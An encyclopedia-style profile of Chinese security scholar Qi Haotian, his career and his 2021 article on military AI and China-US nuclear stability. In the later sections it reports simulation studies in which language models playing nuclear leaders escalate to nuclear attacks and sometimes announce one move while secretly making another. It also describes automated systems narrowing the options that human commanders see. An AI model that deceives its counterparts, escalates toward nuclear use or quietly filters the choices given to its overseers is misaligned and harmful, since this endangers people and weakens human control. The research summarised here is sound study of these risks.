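# Qi Haotian: Career and Writings on Military Technology and International Security

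## Education, university posts and fields of research

Qi Haotian (祁昊天) is a Chinese scholar of international security. He studies how changes in military technology affect relations between states, especially the risk of war between nuclear-armed rivals such as China and the United States. He earned his doctorate at Georgetown University in Washington and is a tenured associate professor in the Department of National Security Studies at Peking University's School of International Studies in Beijing. He also holds posts in several of the university's research institutes. His writings on military artificial intelligence (AI) include a 2021 article and a 2026 essay.

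### Doctorate and academic rank

Peking University has published little about Qi's education. In its list of master's thesis supervisors for 2022–2023, the university credited him with a PhD from Georgetown and gave his rank as assistant professor. The entry does not include any earlier degree, his dissertation title or the year of his doctorate. It also has no publications, though most of his colleagues' entries do. The School's later profile of him omits his education. Neither document gives the date of his appointment, but he had joined the School by the time of the 2022–2023 list.

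Qi rose from assistant professor to tenured associate professor between December 2023 and April 2026. Peking University's *2023年简讯合订本*, the School's collected news bulletins for 2023, lists him as an assistant professor at a conference of five universities in South Korea on 15 and 16 December of that year. By April 2026 he was a tenured associate professor, according to the School's profile page, Peking University's *Qi Haotian*. The word "tenured" probably matters, since the School's bulletins use "tenured associate professor" (长聘副教授) for some staff and plain "associate professor" (副教授) for others.

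Three other pages might seem to narrow the gap, because all three still called him an assistant professor well after 2023:

- SCSPI's *Qi Haotian*, an author page on the site of a Chinese research project about the South China Sea, did so in October 2025.
- Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding's *QI Haotian*, a staff page, did so in January 2026.
- Normandie pour la Paix, a French peace forum, did so in its speaker biography in April 2026.

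Taken at face value, the first two would put the promotion in 2026. That is possible, but they are weak evidence. Short biographies often stay online unchanged for years, and the French one was out of date, since the School's own profile listed the higher rank that same month. The institute's page may be slightly more reliable because Qi is the institute's secretary general, but it doesn't show when it was written either. The evidence fits a promotion at any time from the end of 2023 to April 2026.

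### Which department

Qi's entry in Peking University's 2022–2023 list is also inconsistent, giving his department as the Department of National Security in English and the Department of International Organizations and International Public Policy (国际组织与国际公共政策系) in Chinese.

He may have changed departments, and someone may have updated only one half of the list. His teaching at the time would fit either department, since it included introductory courses in both international public policy and national security. But the disagreement could also be a clerical error, because the list has others like it. One colleague, Liu Lianlian, appears under international organizations in English and under international politics in Chinese. Another, Lu Xiao, is an associate professor in English and an assistant professor in Chinese. The Chinese title seems to have been right, because the School's bulletin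 still used it in June 2023. So there is no general rule for preferring one language over the other.

The Chinese-language annual report (*年报*) of Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, dated December 2023, lists Qi in the national security department (国家安全学系), as does the School's profile of April 2026. These documents do not establish when he joined the department.

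### The reported move to Fudan

Qi's reported move to Fudan University in Shanghai is unconfirmed, because no dated Fudan page naming him has been found. The latest dated evidence of his employer is *Commentaries by Qi Haotian*, his author page on the commentary website China-US Focus, which still listed him at Peking University in June 2026.

Qi Haotian is easy to confuse in a search with Qi Huaigao (祁怀高), an international relations scholar at Fudan University with the same surname. According to Fudan's staff page *祁怀高* (2022, with updates to October 2026), Qi Huaigao trained as a historian, received his doctorate from Wuhan University in 2007 and has taught at Fudan since 2010. He is deputy director of Fudan's Institute of International Studies and works on China's diplomacy with its neighbours and on maritime boundaries. His career and research subjects differ from Qi Haotian's.

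### Teaching

Qi teaches in Chinese and English, and his courses range from compulsory undergraduate introductions to doctoral seminars. As of April 2026, Peking University listed ten of his courses.

| Course | Students | Language | Qi's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to National Security Studies | Undergraduates, required | Chinese | Instructor |
| Introduction to International Public Policy | Undergraduates, required | English | Instructor |
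| Political Game Theory | Undergraduates and graduates, elective | Chinese | Instructor |
| International Security Studies | Undergraduates, elective | English | Instructor |
| Understanding World Politics | Graduates, elective | Chinese | Instructor |
| Theories and Practices of National Security | Doctoral students, required | Chinese | Co-instructor or contributor |
| International Politics and Area Studies | Doctoral students, required | Chinese | Co-instructor or contributor |
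| International Relations Theory | Doctoral students, required | Chinese | Co-instructor or contributor |
| International Security and Strategic Studies | Graduates, elective | Chinese | Co-instructor or contributor |
| Social Research Methods | Master's students in public policy, required | Chinese | Co-instructor or contributor |

Technological Changes and National Security, the course title closest to Qi's research, was among his courses in the 2022–2023 list and in the institute's December 2023 report, but it is not among the ten now listed. The School may have moved its content into another course or stopped offering it.

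Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does, has been a constant in Qi's work. In an arms race, a standard example, two states would both be better off if neither built a new weapon, but both build it because each fears being the only one without it. The theory shows how two governments can reach a bad result that neither wanted, even when both act rationally, which is a large part of why people who study conflict use it.

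Qi also led a project that used game experiments to help teach national security studies. The project was part of Peking University's undergraduate teaching reform programme for 2022, and he completed it in late March 2023, according to the university. In such experiments, students typically play the rival sides, make choices under fixed rules and then compare what they did with what the theory predicts.

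National security studies is a young discipline in Chinese universities, and the deans of its schools held their first national forum only in August 2023. Qi has had a small part in building the discipline. On 27 March 2023, he and Yu Tiejun, the head of his department, spoke about writing textbooks at a meeting of its national evaluation group, a panel under the State Council's committee on academic degrees.

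### Research fields

The School's profile lists four research fields for Qi: technological change as it affects national security, military strategy and technology, conflict management, and social science methodology. According to Peking University, his recent work deals with new military technologies, how governments might regulate them, and how they affect security relations between states.

The first three fields overlap a good deal. The first is the broadest and covers how changes in technology affect a country's security. Military strategy and technology is narrower and covers what a new weapon or sensor lets an armed force do, and how its commanders should then plan. Conflict management is the study of how rivals keep a dispute from turning into a war, or a small war from growing. Qi took up questions of this sort at Renmin University, also in Beijing, in early 2023. In February he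 spoke about the strategic and military lessons of the first year of the war in Ukraine, and in March he was a discussant on how unmanned weapons affect international security.

Methodology, which concerns how social scientists reach their conclusions, is the only one of Qi's fields that is not about war. Its label has also changed the most. In December 2023 Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies paired it with the philosophy of science. In January 2026 the staff page at the Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding still listed "quantum social science" as a separate area. This small and disputed field borrows from quantum physics to explain human behaviour. Some of its researchers use only the mathematics, for instance to model why people answer two questions differently when the order changes. Others argue that the mind is literally a quantum system.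 The institute did not explain the term, so it is unclear which approach interested Qi, and the School's profile of April 2026 does not include it.

### Terms used in his field

Strategic stability means that neither of two nuclear-armed rivals has a strong reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A state that is sure of this ability can wait in a crisis, and its rival knows that an attack would bring nuclear retaliation.

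A made-up case shows what happens when that ability comes under threat. Country A has 100 nuclear missiles, all in silos whose positions country B knows. B's weapons have become accurate enough to destroy 90 of them in a surprise attack, and its missile defences can shoot down ten more in flight. If B attacks first, its defences stop A's ten surviving missiles, and A cannot hit back. If A fires first, it can use all 100, including against B's launchers. In a crisis, A's leaders therefore have a reason to fire if they merely suspect that B is about to, even if they don't want war. B's leaders can work this out, which gives them a reason to fire first.

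Suppose A had put 20 of its missiles on submarines that B cannot find. The same attack destroys 72 of the 80 missiles in silos, leaving eight there and 20 at sea. B's defences stop ten of these 28, so 18 get through. A can wait for better information, and B has far less to gain from attacking.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a scholar of strategic stability would care about sensors and software as well as warheads. If B found a way to track those submarines, the pressure to fire first would return without either side adding a missile. It might return even if A wrongly believed that B could track them.

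Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the Chinese military term for warfare built around AI, the stage after "informatized" warfare, which is built around information technology. Roughly, in informatized warfare a network carries a drone's pictures to a commander, who has to make sense of them. In intelligentized warfare, software would also pick out likely targets and suggest what to do about them.

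Track II dialogue means unofficial talks between experts from different countries, while Track I talks are between governments. Track II participants are usually academics, retired officers and former officials. Because they do not speak for their governments, they can try out ideas, such as a limit on a type of weapon, that a serving diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer.

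## Research institutes, expert dialogues and the range of his publications

Besides teaching, Qi has posts in three research institutes at his university. According to Peking University, he is a senior research fellow at the Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS), secretary general of the Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding, and deputy director of the Center for International Security and Peace Studies. This work has put him in contact with many foreign scholars, mostly Americans. But Tsinghua, another Beijing university, organised or co-organised most of the AI meetings he is known to have attended in 2023.

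### The three institutes

Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS, 国际战略研究院) opened in October 2013 as part of the School of International Studies and grew out of a centre founded in 2007. It is not the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, which has the same initials. Its staff study China's international surroundings and the strategies of other countries, publish the journal *China International Strategy Review*, and host a yearly meeting of scholars and former politicians. According to the institute, it also does commissioned research for government and military bodies, including the foreign ministry and the National Defense University.

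The institute's annual report for 2023 gives Qi's title as 特约研究员, roughly "specially invited research fellow". "Senior research fellow" sounds grander but is probably the English version of the same title, though he may have been promoted since. Ten people had the title in the report, three of whom worked at other universities. They are listed separately from the institute's five core researchers, so the post looks like an affiliation rather than a second job. The report also names the leaders of several research projects, and Qi isn't one of them, so his post is not evidence that he has worked on the government commissions.

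Much less is public about the Center for International Security and Peace Studies (国际安全与和平研究中心). Qi was already its deputy director in December 2022, according to his entry in *Global Security Governance* (2022), a conference manual from Peking University's School of International Studies. In September 2023 the center held a seminar on building an "intelligent" simulation system to support decisions on national security. Planners typically give such a system a crisis and a possible response, and it works out what might follow, so that they can compare options in advance. The topic is close to Qi's interests in game theory and military technology, but the School's notice of the seminar names no participants.

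The Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding almost certainly has a different name in Chinese, 中外人文交流研究基地 ("research base for people-to-people exchange between China and other countries"), since Qi is secretary general under both names. In 2023 it helped to run a forum at the foreign ministry on China's Global Security Initiative, published rankings of "smart cities" and held closed-door talks about Taiwan with the George Bush Foundation from the United States.

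A secretary general in a Chinese research institute usually handles organisation, and here Qi ranked below a director and an executive director. Peking University recorded several things he did as secretary general in 2023, including these:

- In April he commented on student presentations at a joint event with Georgetown, where he had taken his doctorate.
- In September he chaired a lecture by Roh Jae-heon, the son of a former South Korean president.
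- In October he presented the institute's index of people-to-people exchange around the world. It is unclear whether he helped to write it.

The university's notice of the Taiwan talks doesn't name him.

### The South China Sea initiative

The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI) also has a page for Qi. It gives his name and university title but lists no articles, so it does not show that he has written for the project or holds a post in it.

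The project's Chinese name, 南海战略态势感知计划, describes its purpose better than the English one. 态势感知 means situational awareness, which is perceiving what is happening on a battlefield, understanding it and predicting what comes next. The project's website has sections for reports, maps, analysis and events.

### Talks with foreign experts

The fullest record of Qi's meetings is for 2023, when the School's news bulletin named him in more than 40 entries. Most entries are a sentence or two long. They usually give the date, the host and the subject, and sometimes his role, but not what he argued. The year may not be typical, because Chinese scholars were just resuming foreign travel after the pandemic.

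These were his main meetings with foreign experts that year:

| Date (2023) | Organiser | Subject | Qi's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, Singapore | Closed-door forum between China, the US and Singapore | Participant |
| 8 May | Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (online) | AI governance | Participant, for the IISS |
| 28 September | Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (Milan) | AI governance | Speaker |
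| 29 September | The same Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank (Milan) | AI dialogue, eighth round | Speaker on military AI |
| 3–5 October | IISS and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Washington) | Restoring academic exchange between China and the US | Member of the Chinese delegation |
| 21–22 November | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | New technologies and strategic stability | Speaker on AI and strategic stability |
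| 11–13 December | Geneva Centre for Security Policy | Nuclear security and risk among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | Speaker |

Whether any of Qi's meetings were Track II talks has to be judged from what is known about each one, because the bulletin never uses the Chinese term for Track II (二轨) for them. It does use the term for a meeting on China and Australia that one of his colleagues attended.

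The Milan talks of 29 September are the clearest example of Qi's part in expert dialogues. Two non-government institutions, one from each country, ran the talks and had already held seven rounds. Qi spoke about simulated scenarios involving military AI and its implications for international security. In such exercises, experts from both sides usually work through an invented crisis, such as an AI system on a patrol ship mistaking a civilian drone for an attacker and firing. One team would decide how to explain the incident and the other whether to believe the explanation, and then they would compare their reasoning. They may learn where their governments would misread each other without revealing real plans.

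The Singapore forum in April probably counts too, since it was a closed meeting run by a university institute. The December seminar on nuclear risk is harder to classify because the bulletin doesn't list the other participants. Governments sometimes send officials to such meetings, which people in the field then call "Track 1.5". The November meeting in Singapore looks more like an academic conference.

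The Washington trip focused more on academic exchange than on military matters. Twelve Chinese scholars held closed discussions with 18 Americans. The delegation then met officials from the State Department, the National Security Council and the Defense Department, along with congressional staff and journalists. Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies judged that the exchange had helped to ease relations between the two countries, but it was an organiser assessing its own event. There is no record of what Qi told the American officials, or of whether he spoke to them.

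He also met Americans who came to Beijing. In July he joined an exchange with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation. In October he and five colleagues received a delegation from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, another private group, to discuss Taiwan and security in the Asia-Pacific. In November he met Neil Thomas, a researcher at the Asia Society, to talk about US policy towards China and the coming American election.

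Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy was involved in four of Qi's six meetings on AI in 2023. Besides the two Milan meetings, it hosted a seminar in Beijing on 10 September, where he spoke about governing the risks of military AI, and a session of its project on AI and international security on 24 November. He probably took part more as a specialist on military technology whom Tsinghua wanted to include than as a representative of his own institutes.

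In a 2026 essay, Qi makes a general case for Track II work, but the essay doesn't show that he took part in it himself. The French forum Normandie pour la Paix has a speaker profile of him with no sessions listed, so the profile doesn't confirm that he ever spoke there.

### Conferences and lectures in China

Judging by their titles, Qi's talks inside China cover more than AI. One recurring subject is how nuclear-armed rivals avoid war. In February 2022 he spoke at a National Defense University seminar on what the United States and the Soviet Union had learned about managing crises, and what this might mean for China and the United States, according to *2022年简讯合订本*, the 2022 bulletin of Peking University's School of International Studies. The best-known example of such learning is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when slow messages had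 made a dangerous situation worse.

In June 2023 he was a discussant at a Tsinghua forum on whether having more nuclear weapons makes deterrence more effective. A few missiles that a rival can't find may deter it better than many in known silos. Qi commented on both the theory and the technical questions.

He also follows the American armed forces. The Chinese version of his biography in the 2022 manual lists "research on the US military" (美军研究) among his fields, but the English version omits it. In August 2023 he spoke about changes in American military strategy and technology at a forum for young scholars of the United States.

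On 11 December 2022, Qi was one of six speakers in an online session on the security policies of different countries at the Beijing Forum, a yearly academic conference that Peking University hosts. The others included William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College and Chikako Ueki of Waseda University. Each speaker had ten minutes. The conference manual, printed by Peking University's School of International Studies, does not list titles for the talks.

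Two talks from spring 2023 were more theoretical. In April he presented a paper on military operational systems and "signalling games" between allies (军事作战体系与同盟信号博弈). In a signalling game, one side knows something the other doesn't, and its actions can reveal what it knows. How a state organises its army and where it bases it can be signals of this kind. For example, a state might promise to defend an ally that can't tell whether the promise is sincere. Stationing troops in the ally's country makes the promise more believable, because a state that was bluffing would be less willing to accept the expense and risk.

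The other talk, in May, was about traditional theories of international relations and the "possibilities and myths" of a turn to quantum social science. This helps a little to explain what drew Qi to that field. The word "myths" (迷思) suggests that he was examining its claims critically and perhaps doubted some of them. It still doesn't show whether he favoured the purely mathematical version.

Qi has spoken to both military and financial audiences. In January 2023 he gave a talk on security relations between China and the United States for the bank Morgan Stanley, with more than 1,700 investors and representatives of 303 Chinese companies taking part. In March he joined a National Defense University seminar on developing data systems, and in June he lectured at the Air Force Command College on how to direct intelligentized warfare. These invitations show that military colleges wanted to hear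 from him, but they are not evidence that the armed forces adopted any of his ideas, nor is the Morgan Stanley talk evidence that investors did.

### Publications

Apart from his two main texts on military AI, Qi's documented publications are about national security as a subject of study. Peking University lists two Chinese articles by him from 2023, and a second journal reprinted one of them. That list covers only one year, so it does not show his whole output.

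| Title | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 国家安全系统理论刍议 ("A preliminary discussion of the systems theory of national security") | *国际政治研究*, 2023, no. 1; reprinted in *社会科学文摘*, 2023, no. 9 | Security theory |
| 国家安全学学科建设思考 ("Thoughts on building the discipline of national security studies") | *大学与学科*, 2023, no. 1 | Academic discipline |

The first title could mean a theory of the national security system, the institutions that protect a country. More likely it means systems theory applied to national security, because 系统理论 is the standard Chinese term for systems theory, the study of how parts affect one another so that the whole behaves in ways nobody could predict from the parts alone. Suppose a government bans foreign computer chips. Its armed forces no longer depend on a rival's factories, but its companies fall behind, tax revenue drops and there is less money for defence. An analyst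 who looked only at the supply of chips would call the ban a success. This example is not taken from Qi's article.

The article first appeared in a journal with close ties to the School, whose dean became the journal's chief editor in 2023. The reprint in *社会科学文摘* is a slightly better sign of outside interest, since the digest selects work from other journals. The distinction is modest, though, because the digest also carried pieces by two of his colleagues that year.

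Qi's article on the discipline is related to his work on courses and textbooks. Peking University's School of International Studies had founded its national security department only in April 2022, and the Beijing Forum manual shows that he was a member by that December, so he was writing about how to build the subject while his own department was building it. On 16 December 2022 he reported to the national evaluation group on progress with two planned textbooks. One was on national security thought (国家安全思想), which could mean either the history of ideas about national security or present-day thinking, and the other was on financial security (国家金融安全学). The School does not say whether he was writing either book himself or reporting for a team. A team effort is more likely because financial security is some distance from his usual subjects.

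## The 2021 article on AI and China-US military stability

Qi's main academic text on military AI, *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability* (2022), appeared in English in the 2021 volume of *China International Strategy Review*, the journal of the institute where he is a research fellow. The journal received it in September 2021, accepted it six weeks later and put it online in January 2022. Qi argues that AI can damage stability between the two countries both when it works and when it fails. A sensor network that could find hidden missiles would alarm the country that owns them, and one that mistook a fishing boat for a warship could start a crisis by accident.

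He had published a three-page version in April 2021 in *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a collection of Chinese and American views from the United States Institute of Peace. There he listed several challenges: poor training data, opaque algorithms, threats to nuclear forces, blurred lines between conventional and nuclear operations, and speed. In the longer article, he sorted these into strengths and weaknesses and added cyber conflict, ethics and an argument from game theory.

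### What the two militaries expected

According to Qi, armed forces mainly hope that AI will give them better situational awareness. Some planners only want software to sort data faster, as in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses algorithms to interpret drone footage. Others want machines that can act where nobody can direct them, such as drones flying alongside a fighter jet. The most ambitious expect an entirely new kind of war, too fast and complex for human biology to handle.

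Qi doubted much of this. In his scheme, machines are better at perceiving the present situation, while people are better at understanding where events are heading. For example, a satellite system might count every truck leaving a base, but an experienced officer would be better at judging whether they were headed to an exercise or a war.

He put China behind the United States in basic research on algorithms, software frameworks and advanced chips, but thought it had an advantage in data because it faced fewer obstacles to collection. That advantage may not extend to military data, such as recordings of enemy submarines, which can be scarce even in a country with plenty of civilian data. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a Georgetown research centre's study of Chinese experts' writings, found that the experts worried about how the armed forces collect, manage and analyse data, and about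 the quality of military sensors.

### Dangers from AI that works

Qi lists six dangers from AI's strengths. The first is the game-theory argument, which is evaluated separately below. The second is a direct threat to nuclear forces. Better surveillance and automatic target recognition could let a stronger power, such as the United States, track and target a smaller arsenal, such as China's. That would weaken the smaller power's second-strike capability.

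Qi adds that the stronger power doesn't need to have this ability, as long as its rival thinks it does. He doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is fairly clear. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody can inspect another state's tracking software. If Chinese leaders suspect that American software can follow their submarines, they have to plan for it, perhaps by building more missiles or by preparing to launch as soon as their sensors report an attack. An American denial would hardly reassure them, since Washington would deny having the ability whether or not it had it. A government might also overrate its own software and believe it could disarm its rival.

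Whether AI could expose a nuclear arsenal is disputed. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to find every submarine at once in a vast, noisy ocean, and the defender could hide its mobile missiles with decoys, camouflage and tunnels. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers, makes the opposite case but sets out much the same conditions for a successful strike. The attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers almost simultaneously. The two sides disagree about whether a large lead in AI could ever allow an attacker to meet those conditions, but Qi's point about perception holds either way.

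The third danger he identifies is that AI blurs the line between conventional and nuclear operations. It could help non-nuclear weapons destroy missiles in hardened silos. The attacker might consider such a strike limited, but the victim would see its deterrent disappearing and have a reason to fire its remaining missiles.

The fourth danger, cyber conflict, is similar. Defensive measures in a computer network can look like preparations for an attack, and Qi thinks the US doctrine of "defending forward" makes the two even harder to tell apart. A state whose warning systems stop working may escalate while it still can.

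The fifth danger is that faster analysis and decisions leave less time for diplomacy, so a crisis could become a war, or a conventional war could turn nuclear, before anyone manages to mediate. Qi repeated this worry in his 2026 essay for China-US Focus.

The sixth, ethical misjudgment, is the least developed. Qi mentions US special forces in Afghanistan whose mission failed after shepherds spotted them. A system that optimized only for efficiency might recommend killing civilians in such a case. That is a serious moral objection, but he barely explains how such a misjudgment would make war between China and the United States more likely.

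American analysts have divided up the risks differently. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes five pathways to conflict or nuclear threats. Several overlap with Qi's, including surveillance and the effects of AI on decisions. But the first, that many separate improvements could add up to a Chinese military edge, is not among the dangers Qi identifies. His main nuclear worry is that American technology could expose Chinese forces. In the USIP collection, Lora Saalman gave more weight than Qi to possible benefits. She listed four areas in which AI could either stabilise or destabilise relations, including arms control verification. Qi also accepts that AI can help with verification, and that simulations can show leaders the consequences of their actions, but he expects AI to do more harm than good.

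### Testing the "shadow of the future"

The first danger Qi describes concerns the "shadow of the future", the influence that rivals' expected later dealings have on what they do now. A long shadow gives each side a reason to cooperate. Qi argues that AI shortens it, because more precise and efficient weapons lower the value of future payoffs and reduce the likely number of rounds of interaction.

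A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what this would mean. The example is an illustration and is not Qi's. In each round, states A and B choose between cooperating and defecting. The payoffs, with A's first, are those that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use in *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of course slides:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

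If they play once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose they play repeatedly, and that after any defection both sides defect forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one point in the next round. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. A state facing a cooperative rival then compares two totals:

- Cooperating forever gives 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ).
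- Defecting now gives 5 + δ + δ² + …, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5 in *Supergames*, a text on price competition whose payoffs are five times as large.

| Discount factor | Expected rounds | Cooperating forever | Defecting now | Better choice |
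|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Cooperate |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 | Defect |

Qi's logic works in this model, and a fairly small drop in the expected number of rounds is enough to end cooperation. But better weapons could also end it even if the expected number of rounds stayed the same. If the payoff for defecting alone rose from 5 to 7, the threshold would rise to (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or about 0.67, and a discount factor of 0.6 would no longer be enough to sustain cooperation. This seems closer to what precise weapons do, since they change how much a surprise attack can achieve, but Qi doesn't distinguish between the two effects.

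The repeated game is a poor model of nuclear deterrence. Qi says that the possibility of a second strike "iterates the game", but retaliation comes within the same crisis, and there may be no later rounds. INFORMS (2017), a professional society for operations research, published a one-round version. If both sides wait, each gets 0, and if both launch, each gets −10. When both have forces that can survive a first strike, a launch by one side also leaves each with −10, so neither gains by launching, even if there are no future rounds. AI would upset this balance by making the surviving forces easier to find. This is the second danger Qi describes, so for nuclear war, his first danger is mostly the same as his second.

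The one-round game assumes that retaliation is certain, but the economist Alexander Field considers the case where it isn't. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, Field (2014) argues that if an attacker might destroy its rival's weapons or will to retaliate, two rational and purely self-interested states face a prisoner's dilemma that they may play only once. The mathematician John von Neumann concluded that the United States should attack immediately. It didn't, and Field thinks deterrence depends on people being less selfish and less strictly rational than the theory assumes. Other theorists use the game of Chicken, which *Perfect Deterrence Theory* describes as a common model of nuclear rivalry. In Chicken, conflict is the worst outcome for both players. If that model is right, the payoffs above are wrong, because being exploited would be better than mutual defection.

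Qi's argument makes more sense for slower interactions, such as repeated encounters between ships and drones in disputed waters. If one side breaks an understanding there, the other can still respond a month later. Qi mentions disputed territories, but he applies the argument to strategic stability in general.

Experiments also give some evidence of how AI systems behave when time is short. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4's was about 850 in both. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. In a simpler experiment by Payne and Alloui-Cros, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025),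 an OpenAI model always cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of ending after each round. With the payoffs above, that would be a discount factor of 0.25, at which a purely self-interested player would defect. A government therefore couldn't assume that an AI adviser would respond to a short future as the theory predicts.

### Dangers from AI that fails

Qi identifies three dangers from AI's weaknesses, the first being brittleness. A system can fit its training data so closely that it fails in unfamiliar conditions, which an opponent in war has good reason to create. Qi worries that AI might mistake a bluff for the start of a massive attack, or the reverse. Opponents can also deceive AI systems. Small changes to an image's pixels can fool recognition software, and specially made glasses can defeat most face recognition. In theory, he says, a third party could use such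 tricks to make two major powers misread each other.

The second danger is opacity. If commanders can't tell why a system reached its conclusion, they don't know when to trust it, and they can't explain its behaviour to the other side in a crisis. Operators may also misunderstand what an automated system is doing, and those who have been out of the process for a while may not notice when it fails.

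The third danger is again ethical. Qi says that these systems learn from success and failure in past operations but can't identify which lessons they ought to follow. He admits that this resembles the sixth danger from strength. That danger comes from a system pursuing efficiency too well and this one from a system that can't understand moral rules, although one bad recommendation could easily be an example of both.

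### His technical claims five years later

Qi's technical claims reflect a 2021 view of AI, before ChatGPT's release. He described all existing AI as narrow, able to do only the tasks it had been designed and trained for. He thought it lacked common sense and that the existing family of algorithms might be running out of potential. He expected progress to hit fundamental limits without advances such as efficient chips and quantum computers, though he thought there were still uses to exploit.

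Most of this now looks wrong. By late 2026, general-purpose models can write large computer programs, prove major mathematical theorems and carry out software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are still neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, so the advance came from the family of methods he thought might be nearly exhausted, and it didn't require quantum computers. Qi also used "common sense" in a philosophical sense, to mean human-like intention and understanding, and better performance doesn't settle whether AI has those. But it does undermine his practical conclusion that AI was generally unsuitable for general-purpose use.

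Qi's doubts about bluffing were partly right. In Payne's games, models announced one move and could secretly make another. At low stakes, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it announced 84% of the time, but it often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Models also discussed whether their rivals were bluffing. Yet they could fail in the way Qi had predicted, when an opponent broke with its past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini 3 Flash identified a mismatch between its rival's threats and actions, but forecast a conventional move on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack. Human leaders make this sort of mistake too, so it doesn't show that the model understood nothing.

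Reliability is still a problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the options came in a random order each time and the settings allowed some variation. Still, an officer who asked the same question twice could get different advice. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

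The argument from opacity also still applies, in a slightly different form. Language models can now write out reasons for their choices, but Payne leaves open whether those reasons shape the decision or just accompany it. The dangers from strength have probably become more pressing, since they depend on AI performing well.

### Human control

Qi compares two common ways of keeping people in charge. With a human in the loop, a system needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts without prior approval while a person supervises and can intervene. Supporters of the second arrangement say that some threats arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each response, and Qi gives the example of hypersonic missiles. A false alarm from automated sensors that track these missiles could set off a series of escalating reactions, even though such automation may look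 harmless because it is defensive.

Qi thinks a human in the loop only partly helps, because the machine selects much of what the person sees and therefore influences what the person believes. He writes that human control is, "at least partially, … doomed to be neutralized". For example, an officer with four minutes to choose between two responses on a screen could reject both, but she may never learn that the software left out a third or misread the radar.

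This part of his article has aged well. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models can still influence the assessments and options that reach those people. In the benchmark's escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. A person could make every final decision and still get quite different advice depending on which model the government had bought.

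Qi sees two broader attitudes behind the debate. Technological determinists expect AI to transform war and tend to treat its risks as faults that better technology will fix. Those who emphasise human agency ask who should be allowed to use force, and under what rules. He wants a balance, though he seems to sympathise more with the second group. He also says that a human-centred view, rooted in traditional military thought and Marxism, still prevails in the Chinese military.

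There is some support for Qi's description, though official Chinese statements fit it better than some Chinese research does. CSET found that many of the Chinese experts it studied had misgivings about using untrustworthy AI in war. Su and Yuan (2023) report in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* that China insists on human control of weapons in its official papers. But they also quote Chinese research that includes more autonomous nuclear launchers among the ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons.

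His "ultimate" solution is for machines to learn and understand human values instead of just following ethical rules. This is hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the article that AI has no real understanding, and he doesn't explain how machines would gain it.

### Proposals

In the near term, Qi proposes confidence-building measures and more direct exchanges between political and military decision-makers. He wants the two countries to discuss how international law limits military AI, what private companies' dual-use technology means for security, how fail-safe mechanisms should work, and how to reduce the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks on strategic forces. He objects to treating military AI as a national competition, which he thinks only adds to distrust. CNAS, by contrast, recommends negotiating with China while limiting China's progress in military AI and keeping American forces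 at the cutting edge.

Saalman's proposals in the USIP collection are more specific about who should attend the talks. She wanted people who understood machine learning, underwater sensors and nuclear command systems, and thought political scientists should not be central to discussions of cyber threats to nuclear systems. Qi also wanted AI researchers to attend, along with diplomats, military leaders and scholars from several disciplines.

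His long-term proposals ask for more, and he admitted that they were not very feasible at the time:

- sharing AI strategies and military doctrines
- using AI to monitor and verify arms control
- limiting AI weapons in sensitive areas
- exercising restraint over AI in strategic command and control, especially for nuclear weapons
- banning attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces and supply them with information
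- keeping autonomous weapons away from missile submarines, land-based missiles and other strategic assets.

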